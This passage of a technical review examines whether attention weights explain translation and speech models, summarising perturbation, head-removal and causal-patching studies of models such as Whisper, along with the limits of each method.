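With equal weights, attention no longer indicates which source word comes next. A network trained with equal weights learns to work without that information and loses about 10 BLEU points. A network that has learned to rely on its attention loses 29 points if the weights are made equal after training. The 29-point loss better measures how much the trained network depends on its weights, while the 10-point loss shows how much the task requires them.

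Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the networks compute their scores. In the classifiers, a word's score depends only on that word's own hidden state, so they regard attention there as a gate that lets more or less of each word through. In a translator, the score also depends on the decoder state, which changes at every step. This difference doesn't settle whether the weights explain anything, because a gate also determines how much each word contributes. The measured losses are better evidence than whether attention is called a gate.

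### Altering a translator one word at a time

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, applied Jain and Wallace's test to a recurrent German-English translator. At each output step, they replaced the attention weights, checked whether the same word still had the highest probability, and restored the original weights before moving on to the next word. Each test therefore changed one row of the attention matrix and left the earlier words of the translation intact.

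These tests used translations totaling 139,465 tokens. About two thirds were function words, counting punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, and the rest were content words, such as nouns and verbs.

| Change to the weights | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a different position on top | 33% | 6% |
| Equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
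| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| All weight on the last position | 20% | 2% |
| All weight on the top position | 71% | 83% |
| Largest weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86% | 86% |

After each of the first three changes, the position that originally had the most weight no longer outweighs all the others. At least one of these changes left the output word the same for 68% of function words and 21% of content words. Moradi and colleagues read this as evidence against attention as an explanation. They argue that a decision can't have two contradictory justifications, so if the network produces the same word with its weight elsewhere, the original weight can't justify the word.

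In one example, the network translated "für alle verfügbar machen" (make accessible to everyone). When it wrote "accessible", it put most of its attention weight on "verfügbar", the German word for "accessible". The network still wrote "accessible" when the researchers took all the weight off "verfügbar" and put the largest weight on "alle" ("everyone").

The two plots may not contradict each other, though. "Alle" is next to "verfügbar", and the encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so the state at "alle" can contain information about "verfügbar". The network could have used the same German word both times, through two different states. The example is good evidence against treating a column as if it represented a single word, but weaker evidence that "verfügbar" didn't matter.

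The figures for content words also support a causal role for attention. All three changes altered the output for 79% of these words. Only 15% stayed the same when the largest weight was removed, but 83% did when only the top position was kept, as we would expect if that position supplied most of the information. For function words, the gap is much smaller (52% and 71%), which fits their greater reliance on earlier output.

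Moradi and colleagues tried only three alternatives for each word, because nobody can check every possible set of weights. The 68% and 21% are therefore lower bounds, and a wider search would probably find alternatives for more words. The comparison between 15% and 83% doesn't have this problem, because both figures measure one specific change. However, "preserved" means only that the same word remained the most probable. Its probability could have fallen from 0.9 to 0.3, which Jain and Wallace would have counted as a large change.

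The content words that most often stayed the same include "bit" (88% of its occurrences), "course" (87%) and "states" (73%). These words often complete a familiar phrase, such as "a little bit", "of course" or "United States", so the decoder may have produced them with little information from the source.

The model still produced the end-of-sentence token in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain why a translation stops, and they advise against using it to investigate translations that stop too early. In another test that supports this, they put all the weight on the last encoder state, and the model still produced 99% of end-of-sentence tokens and 98% of full stops. Both tokens get the same context vector in this test, so only the decoder's state can determine which comes next.

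Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that the inputs a network attends to can differ from the inputs it relies on, in both translation and classification.

### Removing attention heads

A transformer has many attention matrices for each sentence, so a natural test is to switch off whole heads. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) did this to an English-French translator with six layers and 16 heads per layer, without training it further. Removing one head at a time from the encoder's self-attention changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and four of those eight removals raised it.

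They then removed all the heads in a layer except the most useful one. The table gives the change from the full network's BLEU score of 36.05.

| Type of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
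| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

Translation seems to depend most on cross-attention in the top layer. But when researchers measured word alignments at the output step in each layer of German-English transformers, the layer below the top gave much better alignments than the top layer. These findings come from different networks and languages, so they only suggest that the layer with the best alignments need not be the one that translation depends on most.

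Removing 15 heads from one of the lower cross-attention layers seems to have almost no effect on translation. The other layers still supply information from the source, so this doesn't mean the lower layers are useless. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from all the cross-attention layers together, translation quality collapsed once more than 60% were gone. By contrast, BLEU was still around 30 with only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention.

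In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed heads from an English-Russian translator while continuing to train it, so that the network could adjust. They gave every head a gate and added a penalty for open gates. The gates on encoder self-attention heads closed first, and those on cross-attention heads stayed open longest, mostly in the upper decoder layers. With 12 of its 48 cross-attention heads and fewer than 12 self-attention heads in each of the encoder and decoder, the network scored 28.9 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full network.

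That network had lost 75% of its cross-attention heads, more than enough to ruin Michel and colleagues' translator. The languages and network sizes differ, but further training is probably the main reason for the different results. As Voita and colleagues removed heads from the encoder, they saw the remaining heads take over some of the lost functions. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations too. Removing heads with further training therefore shows how few heads a translator can work with. To find out which heads a finished network uses, researchers have to keep its other parameters unchanged.

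### Causal tests in speech models

An attention plot records a single run of the network and can't show what would have happened if something had been different. An intervention compares two runs that differ in one respect, so any difference in the output must come from that change. Interventions can also test parts of the network that the plot doesn't show.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, used interventions to find out why Whisper sometimes repeats the same words over and over. One of their methods, patching, mixes the output of a chosen component with the output that the same component gives for another recording:

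$$\tilde a=(1-\lambda)\,a^{\text{original}}+\lambda\,a^{\text{reference}}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much of the original is replaced by the reference, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The reference recording was white noise. Another method, ablation, sets the component's output to zero. Changing cross-attention reduced the repetition, but changing self-attention or the feed-forward layers did not. This ties the repetition to the link between sound and text, whether or not the attention weights look unusual.

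Glazer and colleagues also made 700 recordings in which a speaker says something unexpected, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. They conclude that the context already biases the encoder's states. If so, the transcript could be wrong even when cross-attention points to exactly the right stretch of sound.

Whisper also invents text for recordings without speech, and the decoder's self-attention contributes to this. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) switched off 20 decoder self-attention heads one at a time. Invented text became less common in eight cases, by more than 30% in one of them, and more common in the other twelve. These heads attend to earlier text rather than to sound, so inspecting cross-attention could not have identified them.

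### When the change is unnatural

Changing the attention weights can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. The output then shows how the network responds to that state, which may have little to do with how it normally works.

One of the tests by Moradi and colleagues seems to have this problem. They set all the attention weights to zero, which softmax can never do, so the context vector was empty. No content words survived, and 9% of function words did, all of them commas. The translations contained 8,582 commas, about 9% of all function words, so nearly every comma must have survived. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the decoder is very good at predicting commas without attention, but a network that wrote a comma at every step, whatever the sentence, would give the same result. The test may therefore show only which word this network produces when its context vector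 is empty.

Removing heads carries a similar risk, because taking away 15 of 16 usually makes the layer's output much smaller as well as removing information. Part of the 13.56-point loss in the top cross-attention layer may come from this change in size, since no later layer can correct it. Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights to avoid a similar effect.

Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes backup heads, which become active only when another head is missing. If a backup takes over, the output stays the same even though the network normally uses the removed head. So if removing a head changes the output, that is good evidence that the head contributes, but an unchanged output is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

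*SpeechSplice* replaces encoder states, which is a more natural intervention. The new states come from the same encoder reading the same sentence with only the chosen word changed, so the decoder receives states of a familiar kind. In a listening test with 500 judgments for each of three languages, native speakers heard the original and the altered speech and chose which one contained the intended word, with the option of choosing neither. They chose the altered version 98.6% to 100% of the time. This shows that the replacement produced the intended word, which is a much more specific result than a change in the sound. A separate test found no significant difference in naturalness.

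The test that blocked cross-attention to those positions also had a suitable control. Blocking alone could damage the speech, so the researchers compared altered and unaltered speech under the same block.

The same study compared ten speech synthesisers and found that the replacement worked more often in those with cross-attention than in those that process text and speech as one sequence. In the single-sequence models, the replacement may have come too late, because the researchers replaced the text states just before the last layer, after the speech positions had already attended to the text in every earlier layer. The result therefore doesn't show that these models use the text less.
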